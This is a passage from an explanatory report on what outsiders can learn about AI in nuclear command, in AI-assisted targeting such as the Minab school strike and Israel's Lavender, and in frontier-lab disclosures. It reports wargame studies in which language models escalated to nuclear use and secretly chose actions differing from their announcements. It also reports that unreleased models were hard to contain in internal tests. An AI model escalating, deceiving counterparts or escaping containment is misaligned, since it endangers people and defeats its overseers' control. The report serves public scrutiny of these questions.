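| Decision support | Strategic Command uses AI to interpret large streams of data | Commander's testimony | Whether the results reach the President, and in what form |

The entry on communications comes from War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, which adds that the Pentagon is mainly interested in AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work.

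### Russia, China, Britain and France

For the other four countries, outsiders have little information beyond pledges, a few official descriptions of hardware and rivals' statements. Russia inherited a partly automated launch system from the Soviet Union, but its government has not explained what software the system uses now. The Pentagon's 2025 report on China's military describes Chinese satellites that can reportedly detect a missile launch within about 90 seconds. That detection time, reported by an adversary, doesn't show whether a trained model, a simple rule or a person decides that a heat source is a missile.

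Britain and France have promised to keep humans in control, but neither has published a detailed account of the software in its warning and command systems. They may use as much AI as the United States but publish fewer documents and hold fewer public hearings on the subject.

These gaps may themselves be dangerous. Participants in the 2025 workshop worried that a government that knew little about a rival's system might assume the worst, for example that the rival had connected its warning sensors to an automatic launch system.

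### What a released testing manual shows

In October 2018 the Nautilus Institute, a private research group, asked US Strategic Command for documents on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) under the Freedom of Information Act. Two years later it received a redacted copy of Strategic Instruction 526-01, the command's June 2020 manual for testing nuclear weapons. Peter Hayes, the institute's director, explains the manual in detail in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026).

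The manual gives the formula that planners use for the chance of destroying a target. They multiply the chance that the weapon arrives by the chance that it does the desired damage on arrival. The first of these is itself a product:

*chance of arrival = chance of surviving until launch × weapon reliability × chance of getting past defenses × chance of not hitting terrain on the way*

The manual defines a separate figure for command and control: the probability that crews receive a valid launch order and do everything necessary to carry it out in time. The clock starts when headquarters transmits the order and stops when the weapon is released, so it covers decoding, authentication and unlocking. Where feasible, every flight test should start with a practice order. The armed services must also report how reliably airborne command posts can reach missile silos by radio. A connection rate of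 99 percent earns a green grade, and anything below 96 percent is red.

Hayes's most important finding is that planners leave the command figure, which is the chance that a crew receives the order and acts on it, out of a missile's chance of arrival. If a missile works 90 percent of the time and its command figure is 85 percent, the combined chance is 76.5 percent. These numbers are Hayes's illustration, since the real ones are secret. The manual uses the command figure only to spot deficiencies and trends.

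Each service also chooses how to calculate that figure, subject to Strategic Command's approval, and the choice can change the result a great deal. If crews succeeded in 98 of 100 tests over several years and then in only 7 of the next 10, the average would be about 95 percent for all the tests but 70 percent for the latest ten. Someone who saw only the result could not tell whether the system had recently deteriorated.

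Strategic Command withheld the numbers that an outside assessor would most want:

- the measured reliability of command procedures for each type of weapon
- how many tests the services must carry out, and how much statistical confidence they must reach
- how large a decline in performance should cause concern

The number of tests matters because a system that failed one time in ten would still pass 30 tests in a row about 4 percent of the time. A perfect record over a few dozen tests therefore does not demonstrate 99 percent reliability. Strategic Command also withheld some unclassified passages, saying that a reader could combine them to work out classified relationships.

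Hayes infers that the testing system may give commanders false confidence, and that this may make a president more willing to use nuclear weapons. The manual supports the first inference better than the second. Leaving out a factor below 1 makes the chance of arrival look higher than it is, unless planners account for that factor elsewhere. Peacetime tests are also a poor guide to wartime. Hayes cites a 1987 analysis by Ashton Carter, later Secretary of Defense, who argued that no single percentage could describe communications that fail, recover and fail again as an attack proceeds. But nothing in the manual shows that a president has ever seen these figures or relied on them.

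The manual is also less informative about accidental war than it may appear, because it measures whether a valid order gets through, not whether the system might produce an order by mistake. A chain of command that carries out 99 percent of valid orders would probably carry out a mistaken order that looked authentic just as reliably.

Hayes lists other measurements that an AI component would need: how often it raises false alarms or misses real events, how well it resists manipulated data, and how long people take to respond to it. The 2020 manual includes none of these, though he says Strategic Command may have revised it since. The workshop participants knew of no American guidance or metrics for deciding where AI belongs in NC3.

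### What the human-in-the-loop pledges promise

A government that promises to keep a "human in the loop" commits to having a person, not a machine, decide whether to use nuclear weapons. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), seven of the nine nuclear states have made some version of this promise, all except Israel and North Korea.

| Year | Who made the pledge | What humans must control |
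|---|---|---|
| 2022 | United States, in its Nuclear Posture Review | All actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
| 2022 | United States, Britain and France, jointly | All actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use |
| 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| 2024 | US Congress, in a policy statement | The execution of a president's decision, through "positive human actions" |
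| 2026 | Russia, in a report to a treaty conference | Human judgment plays "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" |
| 2026 | United States, in a report to the same conference | Informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |

Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told ChinaTalk that he suggested the American pledge in mid-2021 and that Pentagon officials found the idea strange. By his account, it got into the 2022 review more or less because they had more important things to argue about. The pledge did not come out of a technical review, and since nobody fought over it, it probably didn't require anyone to change a system.

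After Biden and Xi met in November 2024, each government's summary of the meeting affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." Vaddi, who worked on the American side, considers the matching sentences a win but says he would not call them an agreement. They cover only the decision itself, so either country could let AI detect an attack, estimate its size, recommend a response and draft the order, as long as a person approved it.

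The American, British and French wording is broader because it includes the actions that inform a decision, but it does not specify which of those actions are "critical." It could be read as requiring a person to examine the raw sensor data behind every alarm, or only as requiring an officer to read the software's summary to the president. The American text of 2026 drops the words "all actions critical to." Outsiders can't tell whether this widens the commitment, narrows it or leaves it unchanged.

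It is also unclear how much machines would decide after a human orders a nuclear attack. Vaddi imagines a president approving a general plan of attack and autonomous weapons then finding the individual targets. He says no American nuclear weapon works this way today, though in 30 years planners might see benefits in it. McGuire insists that a human must make the first decision to use nuclear weapons, but expects people and machines to share many of the later decisions.

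A person can also be in full control and badly misinformed. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) discusses a CNN report of an incident during the war with Iran. American forces were preparing to board a Chinese ship because an analyst using AI had wrongly reported that it carried parts for nuclear weapons. Military aircraft were already in the air when someone found the mistake. People made every decision, but the CNN report does not explain how the analyst used the AI, so outsiders can't tell how much of the error was the software's.

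### Could anyone check the pledges?

As with warning software, an inspection thorough enough to confirm a promise of human control could show a rival how to defeat the system. AI makes verification harder because a command bunker looks the same from a satellite whether an officer or a program assesses the warning. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* warns that countries may have no means of verifying human control over each other's weapons.

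Several recent proposals would replace the general promise with narrower ones. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly urged nuclear states to publish policies that affirm human control and put it into practice. Kimball wants them to go further and keep AI used for warning physically disconnected from launch systems. He would also ban AI from choosing nuclear targets, and have governments give a standing group of experts regular reports on the AI tools they use. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* adds independent audits, and Williams proposes fail-safe reviews that take account of AI.

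Outsiders could check some government commitments on AI in nuclear command and control more easily than others. Anyone can see whether a government has published a policy, but the policy proves little about its equipment. Regular reports are more useful, since outsiders can compare them with budgets, testimony and earlier reports and ask about contradictions. A rule that two systems must have no connection is easier to audit than a rule that humans must have "meaningful" control, because an auditor can look for a link without judging an officer's state of mind. But the auditor would still have to see the communication lines, which a government would be very unlikely to show to a rival. It might show them to its own legislature's inspectors, but other countries would then have to decide whether to believe the inspectors' findings.

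### Two Soviet systems that outsiders learned about late

The Soviet Union built a computer model to warn of war and a partly automated system to launch missiles. Western outsiders learned of both only after the period when the systems might have mattered most.

The computer model belonged to RYaN, the KGB's attack-warning project. According to the 1990 report of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, it used about 40,000 weighted military, political and economic factors to score Soviet power against American power, which was fixed at 100. Soviet analysts thought their country would be safe at 60 to 70 and dangerously inferior below 40. By 1984 the score had reportedly fallen to 45.

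The public learned about RYaN in stages. In the early 1990s, Oleg Gordievsky, the KGB officer who spied for Britain, published some of the instructions in which the KGB told officers abroad to watch for signs such as unusual activity at government buildings. In 2014, historians published East German intelligence files that included a KGB catalogue of 292 indicators. The Board's description of the scoring came out in 2015, more than 30 years after the model was in use.

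It is still unclear how much Soviet leaders relied on the score. Gordievsky said that because Moscow had asked for alarming signs, KGB officers reported ones they did not believe. His account suggests that the model could have produced a frightening result without any fault in its program, and that inspecting the computer would not have revealed the problem.

The launch system, Perimeter, went on duty in 1985. It was meant to guarantee retaliation if an attack killed the Soviet leadership. Leaders would first have to activate it in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and it lost contact with the General Staff, a small crew in a deep bunker could launch special rockets. These would fly over the country and transmit launch orders to the surviving missiles.

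Bruce Blair, an American nuclear scholar, described Perimeter publicly in October 1993, after interviewing people who had worked on Soviet command systems. Press reports called it a doomsday machine. A few months later Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet officer who had worked on the system, explained that the crew in the bunker still had to decide whether to launch. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed in a newspaper interview that the system still existed.

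Outsiders in 1990 would therefore have missed the most automated nuclear launch system known to have existed, and the first headlines about it, in 1993, overstated how automatic it was. Its purpose is still open to interpretation, and two views of it could both be right. McGuire thinks Moscow built the system because it did not trust its people to carry out a launch order. Yarynich thought the system could make war less likely, since leaders who were sure of retaliation would have less reason to launch on an uncertain warning.

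### What happens when language models play at nuclear war

Because outsiders can't test the military's systems, some have tested commercial language models in simulated crises. An early example is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024), in which eight invented countries, each controlled by a copy of the same model, interacted over 14 turns. The researchers tried five models, all since replaced by better ones. Most escalated, often suddenly and with no reliable pattern, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

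In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set newer models against each other as leaders of two nuclear superpowers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

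The models used tactical nuclear weapons in most of their games: Claude in 86 percent, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. None of them chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. All-out nuclear war occurred only three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme step, which a rule that simulated accidents raised to the maximum. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one.

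Jensen and colleagues found much less nuclear use with a different method. They wrote 151 scenarios, half of them about escalation, and varied the wording and the country the model was advising. Eight models answered each of the 9,514 prompts five times, for 380,560 answers. In the escalation scenarios, each model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers, and to threaten or use them in 8 to 23 percent. The combined share for threats and use averaged 31 percent when the models were advising North Korea and 10 percent when they were advising the United States.

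The two results differ partly because Payne counted games in which a model used a nuclear weapon at least once, while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. Payne's games averaged roughly 16 turns. If a model had a 2 percent chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn, it would use one at least once in about 28 percent of games that long. The rest of the gap probably comes from the design, since Payne's models had opponents, a memory of past betrayals and a contest to win, while Jensen's answered a single question. Payne's percentages are also based on only 14 appearances for each model, counting both sides of its game against itself.

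The benchmark's most useful finding may be how inconsistent the answers were. All five answers to the same escalation prompt agreed only 43 percent of the time. On 24 percent of the prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike at least once and something milder at least once. The result of a single test of what a model "would do" in a crisis therefore depends partly on chance.

These experiments are weak evidence about the systems that armed forces use. Jensen and colleagues warn that a model with its own instructions, documents and tools may behave differently from the basic version they tested. An outsider doesn't know which model a command uses, what secret data it has been given, what questions officers ask it or whether anyone checks the answers. The model may also have a different task, such as summarizing radar reports, that doesn't involve choosing between surrender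 and a nuclear strike. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* objects that such games test a decision that no government is likely to give to a machine.

Shanahan notes that no current simulation captures the complexity of the whole command system in a real crisis, so even the armed forces could not settle the matter with a better war game. The experiments are more useful for suggesting what to ask. For example, a legislator could reasonably ask Strategic Command whether it runs the same query through its software many times, and how often the answers change.

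### Could AI make a false warning less dangerous?

AI could also lower the risk of nuclear war. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) notes that warning systems are already partly automated and that AI could improve how they process, verify and present information. McGuire thinks AI will be "hugely beneficial" to early warning, and Vaddi thinks it might give a president a few more minutes and better evidence. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) describes possible gains in planning, in weapon safety and security, and in predicting when equipment will need repair.

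Barrett and colleagues' model of mistaken launches can be used to estimate roughly how much software could help by speeding up the analysis of alarms. In the model, when a hostile submarine is near the American coast, crews fail to explain about 40 in 100 alarms by the deadline. If software halved the average time they need to explain an alarm, that would fall to about 16 in 100. But software sensitive enough to catch fainter signs of an attack might also raise more alarms. If it raised two and a half times as many, about as many would go unexplained as before.

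Leaders might also lose any extra minutes that AI gives them. The workshop participants feared that faster analysis would encourage leaders to decide faster, and pointed out that governments could gain time in other ways, such as changing their doctrine. AI might help a rival find missile submarines, giving leaders a new reason to fear a first strike. McGuire is "profoundly worried" about this, while Vaddi doesn't think it is close to happening.

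Records could largely show whether AI has made American nuclear warning safer. An assessor would need to compare the yearly number of alarms, and the time crews took to explain them, before and after each new piece of software was introduced. NORAD has such data, at least for its conference calls, but no longer publishes them.

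## What can outsiders find out about AI already used in war?

Outsiders can learn more about AI in conventional war than about AI in nuclear command, because air strikes leave ruins, survivors and missile fragments. They can often establish what a strike hit and who died, but they can seldom determine what the software contributed, because that evidence is in classified systems. The best-documented case is a strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, on February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran.

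American forces planned their strikes on Iran with Palantir's Maven Smart System. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. He said it also identified which unit could best strike each target, and suggested a direction of attack and a munition. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the attackers hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month.

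### What is established about Minab

The school stood beside a base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps and had once been part of the same compound. The Washington Post used satellite images to date the school's separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). A 2018 image shows brightly painted walls and a soccer pitch. The school also had its own website and appeared on Google Maps, according to *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026), which summarizes a Bloomberg investigation.

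Counts of the dead differ somewhat. Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, reports that the local prosecutor counted 156, including 120 children, and independent investigators counted 157, including 123 children. Iranian state media reported 182. The conflict research group Airwars explains in *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* that it published victims' names and ages, so other researchers can check its count.

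American responsibility is also well established, though the US government has not accepted it. The weapon was a Tomahawk missile, which only the United States fired in this war. On May 19 Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, conceded that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. President Trump blamed Iran in March and later said he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what happened.

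### What rests on unnamed officials

Nearly everything the public knows about the software's role comes from anonymous officials. Those who spoke to Bloomberg said American databases still listed the compound as a military site. Staff entered it into Maven with other candidates, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day. Some users expected Maven to flag old or contradictory records, though it is unclear why. An analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database.

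Other accounts put more of the blame on people. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* relays a CNN report in which three sources said that officials, for the sake of "expediency," ignored repeated warnings in the Pentagon's target-development platform to recheck old intelligence. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* also blame people. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concludes that a chatbot such as Anthropic's Claude, which Maven reportedly included at the time, apparently played no decisive part in choosing the target.

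The difference between the Bloomberg and CNN accounts matters for assigning fault. If officers saw an alert and dismissed it, the software may have worked as designed. If they relied on Maven for a warning it could not give, its design and their training were partly at fault. Both accounts could be true if the alerts appeared in a different program from Maven. The sources may also have their own interests. An official who approved the target might prefer to blame the software, and one who championed Maven might prefer to blame its users.

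Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data. After the strike, Palantir added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. This suggests Maven previously had a weaker check or none, but it doesn't show that Palantir broke any obligation.

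### What the Pentagon has not released

Military investigators had preliminarily found by March 11 that the United States was responsible for the strike, according to two officials quoted in The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026). Egypt Independent reports that Central Command received the findings of an independent investigation in April. An official attributed the later delay to the need to examine failures going back years. In July, Stewart and Ali reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026) that members of Congress were pressing for publication. The findings were still secret on November 26, almost nine months after the strike.

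In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth what role Maven and other AI tools played in identifying the school. The Pentagon has given no public answer, citing the investigation. UN investigators wrote to Washington three times and received no reply. In September they found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. They could reach that conclusion without knowing what the software did, because the attacking state has a duty to verify a target whatever tools it uses.

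O'Connor compares the death toll at Minab with that of July 1988, when the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The Pentagon published a censored report about seven weeks later. Crew members had reported that the airliner was descending toward them, but recordings from the ship's computerized combat system showed it climbing, so readers could see that the computer had been right and the crew had misread it. The report did not tell the whole truth, and *Newsweek* later accused the Navy of a cover-up, but it included the kind of evidence that is missing for Minab. Maven's records of what each user saw and approved could probably show whether anyone received a warning.

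### Did AI raise or lower the error rate?

One terrible mistake cannot show whether AI made American targeting better or worse. An assessor would need six facts.

| Fact | Public? |
|---|---|
| Targets the software proposed | Partly: press reports of about 1,000 on the first day |
| Proposed targets that people rejected | No |
| Time people spent reviewing each target | No: officials say only that work on target lists fell from hours to minutes |
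| Targets struck | Yes, as approximate totals |
| Mistaken strikes | Partly: those that outsiders or leaks have revealed |
| Error rate for similar strikes without AI | No |

To separate the software's mistakes from those of its users, outsiders need to know how many targets people rejected. Suppose 10 of 1,000 strikes were mistaken. If the software proposed only those 1,000 targets, its error rate was 1 percent and reviewers caught none of its mistakes. But if it proposed 1,500 and reviewers rejected 500, including 90 civilian sites, its error rate was 6.7 percent and reviewers caught 90 percent of its mistakes. An outsider who examined every strike site would find 10 mistaken strikes in both cases.

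The time spent reviewing each target is just as hard to infer. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but reviews could have taken longer because many teams worked at once and analysts had prepared some targets years earlier. However, Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that the military added hundreds of locations to its potential target lists in the weeks before the war, when there was less time to check them.

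A lower error rate could still mean more dead civilians. If analysts without AI could prepare 200 targets a day and got 2 percent wrong, they would cause four mistaken daily strikes. With software that let them prepare 1,000 and halved the error rate, they would cause ten. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that militaries now use such systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible.

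The most specific public figures on Maven's accuracy come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. According to Air Force Times, which relays the figures, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and less than 30 percent of the time in conditions such as bad weather. The figures are old, and the software has changed a lot since. They also measure how well Maven recognizes objects, such as a truck in a drone video, not whether it would notice that a database entry is out of date. The failure at Minab involved such an entry, which gave the building's location correctly but did not show that it had become a school.

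Researchers have also tried to compare strikes before and after Maven. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined Somalia, where the software arrived in December 2017. He found that civilian harm had increased, and found no evidence that the software had reduced it. But President Trump had loosened the rules for strikes there earlier that year, which could explain an increase on its own. The number of strikes that used Maven is classified, so Shabibi could not compare them with the rest.

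Outsiders may not learn for years that AI had any part in a particular attack. During the 2019 raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State, the US military's AI system Maven detected a vehicle that American observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died, and a third, a farm laborer named Barakat, lost an arm. Barakat said they were civilians on their way home, but the military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Maven's role became public only in 2026, in a book by the journalist Katrina Manson.

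Some of the missing figures may not exist even in secret. Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on preventing civilian harm, told O'Connor that a military that doesn't assess the effects of its operations can't tell whether AI is helping. The Pentagon has cut the staff who would do much of this assessment. According to Torpey, its civilian harm teams shrank by roughly 90 percent to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team went from ten people to one.

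### What Israeli soldiers have revealed

Anonymous soldiers have supplied some of these missing figures for Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024, *+972 Magazine* and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that rated how likely a person was to be a militant. The officers said that at one point it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspects. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was male. A second system, Where's Daddy, alerted the army when suspects entered their family home, and a third, the Gospel, recommended buildings to attack.

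The officers also reported that a check of several hundred names had found Lavender wrong about 10 percent of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, Lavender had wrongly marked about 3,700 people. But the estimate depends on how the army defined a militant, since some of those marked had only a loose connection to Hamas. There is also no published error rate for officers who choose targets without Lavender.

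The Israeli army replied that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must examine each target independently. Both sides agree that a computer system brought together intelligence on suspected militants, but they disagree about whether it rated people and whether analysts really checked the results. Six sources are more credible than one, especially when they admit to things that reflect badly on themselves, but readers cannot examine their documents or ask how typical their units were.

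The army has been more open about the speed of its systems. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that a targeting system had produced 100 targets a day in the 2021 Gaza war, compared with about 50 a year that the army had found previously. He added that the army attacked half of the system's targets. Officials rarely disclose this proportion, though he did not explain why the army did not attack the rest. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024) notes that the Israeli systems are not general-purpose models like ChatGPT, but treats them as a precedent for the errors such models could make in war.

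### Why a supplier may not know how its model was used

The company that trained a model may know no more than the public about its use in a strike. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did not know what role, if any, Claude had played at Minab. He also said that a human makes the final decision. That may accurately describe military policy, but someone who doesn't know how the model was used cannot confirm that people followed the policy in a particular case.

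When a customer uses Claude over the internet, the questions pass through computers that Anthropic can monitor for misuse. On a classified network, the government or a contractor runs a copy of the model on computers cut off from the public internet. The questions and answers may be classified, in which case an Anthropic employee could read them only with a clearance and a need to know, and could not report them to colleagues who had neither. In Maven, officers used Claude through software from another company, Palantir. Palantir is better placed than Anthropic to know what happened, since some of its employees have high-level clearances at Central Command's headquarters.

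In a court filing in March 2026, Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's public-sector business, said the company could not see what military users typed into Claude or change the model during an operation. Anthropic had a motive to stress this, because the government was saying it might sabotage military systems. But the claim fits how classified networks operate.

Military secrecy limits what a company can promise about safety. Anthropic can forbid a use in its contract but may have no way to detect a violation. Its engineers also can't correct a mistake if nobody is allowed to tell them about it.

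### What two lawsuits brought into the open

Ramasamy's statement became public because of a contract dispute. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic did not allow it to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, during the negotiations, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that American forces had used Claude in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. An unnamed official told Axios that Anthropic had asked whether its software was involved. Anthropic denied having discussed specific operations with the Pentagon.

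On February 27, the day before the war with Iran began, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could endanger military systems. The press soon reported that Central Command had used Claude in the opening strikes anyway. Anthropic sued in March. Outsiders learned from the dispute that Claude was in classified use, which uses the company had tried to prevent, and how little the company could see of the military's use. They did not learn what officers asked the model or how often its answers were wrong.

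Another disclosure came from a lawsuit over air pollution. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, had sued Elon Musk's company xAI over gas turbines that power a data center in Mississippi. In June the Justice Department asked the judge to dismiss the suit on national security grounds. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that the department submitted a sworn statement in which Stanley said Maven now used a version of xAI's model Grok for missions "including targeting." According to Gizmodo, a government memo called Grok one of three models able to support critical operations on both Secret and Top Secret networks.

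The headlines went further than the quoted testimony. As quoted in Dawn's *Musk’s Grok used to plot strikes against Iran, US govt reveals*, Stanley credits Maven as a whole with helping American forces hit 2,000 targets in 96 hours. Dawn also reports that Maven had initially run on Claude, and the quote does not show which model did what in those four days. The government had a reason to emphasize Grok's importance, since it wanted to keep the turbines running. It discussed AI targeting when that helped its case, while members of Congress who had asked about Maven and the school were still waiting for an answer.

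### Why public AI rules do not fill the gap

Laws that require openness about AI mostly exclude the armed forces. Article 2(3) of the European Union's AI Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whether a government or a private company operates them. A company that also sells its system to civilian customers in Europe must still follow the act for those sales, but the paperwork would not reveal how an army uses the system. Even without the exemption, the act would not have governed American strikes on Iran.

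In the United States, most federal agencies must publish a yearly inventory of how they use AI. The White House budget office's current instructions, memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025, exempt the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies. In these inventories, outsiders can look up how the Department of Veterans Affairs uses AI, but not whether Central Command uses it to choose targets.

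An earlier reporting rule for AI developers would have helped little. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Khlaaf and colleagues observed in 2024 that almost no existing model passed that threshold, so the rule effectively exempted the models that armed forces were already using. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) adds that no American rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after AI-assisted strikes cause grave civilian harm.

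The Pentagon could publish some of the missing figures without naming a target or describing a sensor. Each year it could report how many targets Maven proposed, what share of them people rejected and how many strikes were later judged mistaken. Outsiders could then begin to compare the software with its users. The rejection rate, like a yearly count of false warnings, would reveal little about how to fool the software, though commanders might object that an enemy could infer from a high rate that it is easy to fool. The Pentagon's own estimate of Maven's accuracy has already been public since 2024.

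## What do AI companies and government testers withhold about the most capable models?

The most capable AI models are usually unreleased, so outsiders cannot test them and know about them mainly from employees and company statements. In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026), Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed their company could safely release its strongest models. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop.

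OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. Neither response contradicts the employees, but neither gives outsiders figures they could use to estimate the risk. A model that is "hard to contain" might leave its test environment once in ten attempts or once in 10,000. Employees may also hear more about failures than about tests that went well.

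Anyone who estimates the danger of AI from public models is therefore studying weaker systems than the most capable ones that exist. A company's staff can use an unreleased model to write code and run experiments, so it could cause harm even if the company never releases it.

### What companies publish about released models

Companies leave a great deal undisclosed, even about the models they sell. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators covering how each company built its main model, what the model can do, and what happened after its release. Companies could submit their own reports, and the researchers compiled public information on those that did not.

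The average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their training compute (the number of calculations used to train a model), how people use the models, and the effects of that use. Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, since the researchers added indicators and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time.

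The index measures openness, not safety. Every indicator counts equally, so a company can make up for silence about a dangerous ability by publishing something harmless. The index also covers only companies' public flagship models, so it leaves out the ones that worried the employees.

### What the law requires, and who may read it

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and its strictest rules apply to frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. In Europe, the AI Act sets duties for companies that offer general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how to meet them. Most large American developers signed the code, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

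| Information | California (large developers) | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| How the company manages severe risks | Public, with redactions | Full version to the EU's AI Office; public summary where needed to assess or reduce the risk |
| Risks of a new model | Public summary at release | Full report to the AI Office; public summary on the same condition |
| Risks from the company's internal use | Summary to state officials, normally every three months | No separate regular report |
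| Serious incidents | To state officials within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | To the AI Office within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Training compute | Not required | To the AI Office on request |

Officials learn more than the public under both systems. California companies send summaries of their internal risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the law exempts these summaries from public records requests. State officials may therefore already have an account of the models that Axios described, though they may lack the staff to judge it. From 2027, the office must publish an anonymized summary of incident reports each year.

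SB 53 lets companies redact their public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, so readers at least learn that something is missing. They must also keep the full version for five years. The law forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. This makes a company's assurance under the law more credible than one made without risk of a penalty.

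### How outsiders overestimated Claude's training compute

Because companies rarely publish training compute, researchers estimate it. One common method is:

*training operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds of training*

Suppose a company trains a model for 90 days on 20,000 chips that can each perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second but run at 40 percent of that speed. The total is about 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, below California's threshold. An outsider who guessed 40,000 chips would get 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> and wrongly place the model above the threshold.

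On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of the training compute of Claude models had typically been too high. He added that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. If these totals include all the fine-tuning that SB 53 counts, California's definition of a frontier model leaves out some of the most capable models. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

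The error also affects explanations of why AI is improving. Suppose a new model performs as well as one trained with last year's methods and 100 times last year's compute. If outsiders think the company used ten times as much compute, they will attribute the remaining factor of ten to better methods. If it used only twice as much, better methods contributed a factor of 50, and restricting the supply of chips would slow progress less than they expected. This matters only if the overestimates grew over time, because overestimating by the same factor every year would leave the growth rate correct.

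Kaplan wrote that improvements in algorithms had dominated recent progress, though compute was still "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Outsiders must take much of this on trust because the records that would confirm it belong to Anthropic.

### The acceleration in OpenAI's records

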